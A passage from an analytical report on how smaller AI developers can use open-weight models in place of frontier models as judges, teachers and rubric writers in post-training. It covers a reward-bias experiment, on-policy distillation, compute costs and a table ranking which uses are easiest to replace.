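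The team then used its judge to provide the reward for training a model that works in English and eight Indian languages. In one test, the model has to find a short answer in a passage written in an Indian language, and is scored on how much its answer overlaps with the correct words. After 20 training steps, that score had fallen from 50.4 to 17.7, while the model's score for following instructions about a supplied text had risen from 60.0 to 64.0.

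Raj and colleagues suspect that the judge scored fuller explanations higher than a few words copied from the passage, although they didn't measure this. Like the copied judge's bias toward dream endings in the earlier example, this bias could have little effect on benchmark accuracy and still distort the reward whenever a question called for a short answer.

The experiment followed one model and didn't compare the open-weight judge with a frontier one. Claude or GPT might have shown the same preference, so the result isn't evidence that open-weight judges are worse. Still, a follower should try a replacement judge in a short training run, and test skills the reward doesn't cover, before relying on the judge's benchmark scores.

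### What a follower gains by running its own teacher

Raj and colleagues repaired most of the damage with on-policy distillation, which a text-only service doesn't allow. The teacher was an earlier version of the same model. With $p_i$ for its token probabilities and $q_i$ for the damaged model's, a simplified form of the loss at each position was

$$L = \sum_{i \in K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + \sum_{i \in K} q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

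where $K$ contains the earlier version's 64 most likely tokens. Suppose the earlier version would end its answer at some point with probability 0.6, and the damaged one with probability 0.01. That token adds 2.46 to the first sum and takes only 0.04 from the second, so the first sum does most to restore a habit the model has dropped. Twenty steps brought the score back to 47.1, which recovered 90% of the loss.

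The method usually needs a teacher and student that use the same tokens, so a follower that wants to use another developer's open-weight model as the teacher may have to choose one from the same model family as the student.

Running an open-weight model itself also protects a follower from a provider's unwanted changes. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 while Zhang, Feng and colleagues were still using it to evaluate QUBRIC, and they had to switch to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the new judge, their starting model's score on a Chinese legal benchmark dropped from 54.0 to 37.1, and they had to regrade every model in the new comparisons. With a downloaded judge, they could have kept the old scale for as long as they liked.

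### Computing and delay

The follower has to supply the computing power. Shen and colleagues needed 0.065 chip-hours per session to run GLM-4.5-Air, or about 1,040 chip-hours for 16,000 sessions. At $2 per chip-hour, each session cost $0.13, compared with about $0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Z.ai's paid service for GLM-4.5-Air was cheaper, at under $0.04 per session. Larger teachers need far more hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of the largest Qwen3.8, would alone fill 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

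A laboratory with plenty of money but few chips may give up more than the price of these hours, because it could use the same chips to train the student. Lambert argues in Interconnects that buying a frontier model's outputs is one of the few ways such a laboratory can get more computing power, and that getting into a banned service is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. A follower can instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. It would again depend on a supplier, but could move the same model elsewhere if that supplier cut it off.

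The best open-weight models also trail the frontier by some months. Yang, Tao and colleagues list Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from the first half of 2026, when GLM 5 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in the same harness. GPT-5.5 reached 82.0% in OpenAI's own harness. The delay matters most for tasks that no open-weight model can yet solve, because these models can't produce successful sessions to use as training data.

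### Frontier outputs at second hand

An open-weight teacher may itself have learned from a frontier model. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning. If so, the students in *SWE-growth*, whose default teacher was Qwen3.6, learned partly from Claude without anyone on the project having to query it.

The connection is weaker for some other teachers. Anthropic dates Zhipu's campaign to June and July 2026, after GLM-4.5-Air and GLM 4.7 had come out, so it can't explain why those two models were better teachers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.3-Codex. Zhipu might have used frontier outputs earlier, or picked them up from the web. Some of the most useful open-weight judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, come from frontier companies. Those companies can't recall the models they have already released, but they could stop releasing new ones.

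The experiments that favoured open-weight teachers still used proprietary models for other steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and tests on which DeepSeek outperformed it as a teacher. Raoof and colleagues raised the student's average score from 14.1 to 17.4 by choosing the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses. They didn't report whether using an open-weight model's response lengths would have worked as well.

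Frontier outputs can therefore be much less valuable to one follower than to open-model developers as a group. To extend the earlier invented example, suppose a frontier teacher brings a student to 55% and the best open-weight teacher brings it to 53%, but the open-weight teacher would have brought it to only 48% if its makers had never used frontier outputs. A single follower that lost access would lose 2 points, whereas the loss would have been 7 points if every developer had been shut out from the beginning. Shutting them all out now wouldn't make existing open-weight models worse, but it might slow the development of the next ones.

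### Which uses are easiest to replace

Writing rubrics is one of the few uses where a controlled comparison favours the frontier model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) replaced GPT-5 with the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B as the rubric writer and left the judge and the other scoring unchanged. Qwen's rubrics worked, but GPT-5's kept some advantage, with the caveat, according to the paper, that the prompts had been built around GPT-5's output. In medicine, *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) got consistent gains from rubrics written by DeepSeek R1.

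The table lists the uses from most to least replaceable. The order is a judgement based on these comparisons and the earlier experiments, and is least certain where no controlled comparison exists. For every use, the loss from switching to an open-weight model could be larger on problems that only frontier models can handle.

| Use | What a follower probably loses | Controlled comparison with a proprietary model |
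|---|---|---|
| Live grades from a detailed rubric | Almost nothing | Two, with leverage between −1.9 and 1.3 points |
| Agent sessions | Nothing on tasks that open-weight models can solve | Three, all favouring open-weight teachers |
| Worked solutions in mathematics and coding | Little | One, with models from 2024 |
| Chat answers | Little | One, with GPT-4 as the proprietary teacher |
| Preference labels | Little, if the follower tests its judge in training | None |
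| Choosing between finished versions | Little for clear winners, more for close ones and long conversations | Saved answers graded again, but no full development programme |
| Writing rubrics | Some quality | One, favouring GPT-5 |
| Writing tasks and tests | Unknown, and probably most on hard problems | None |
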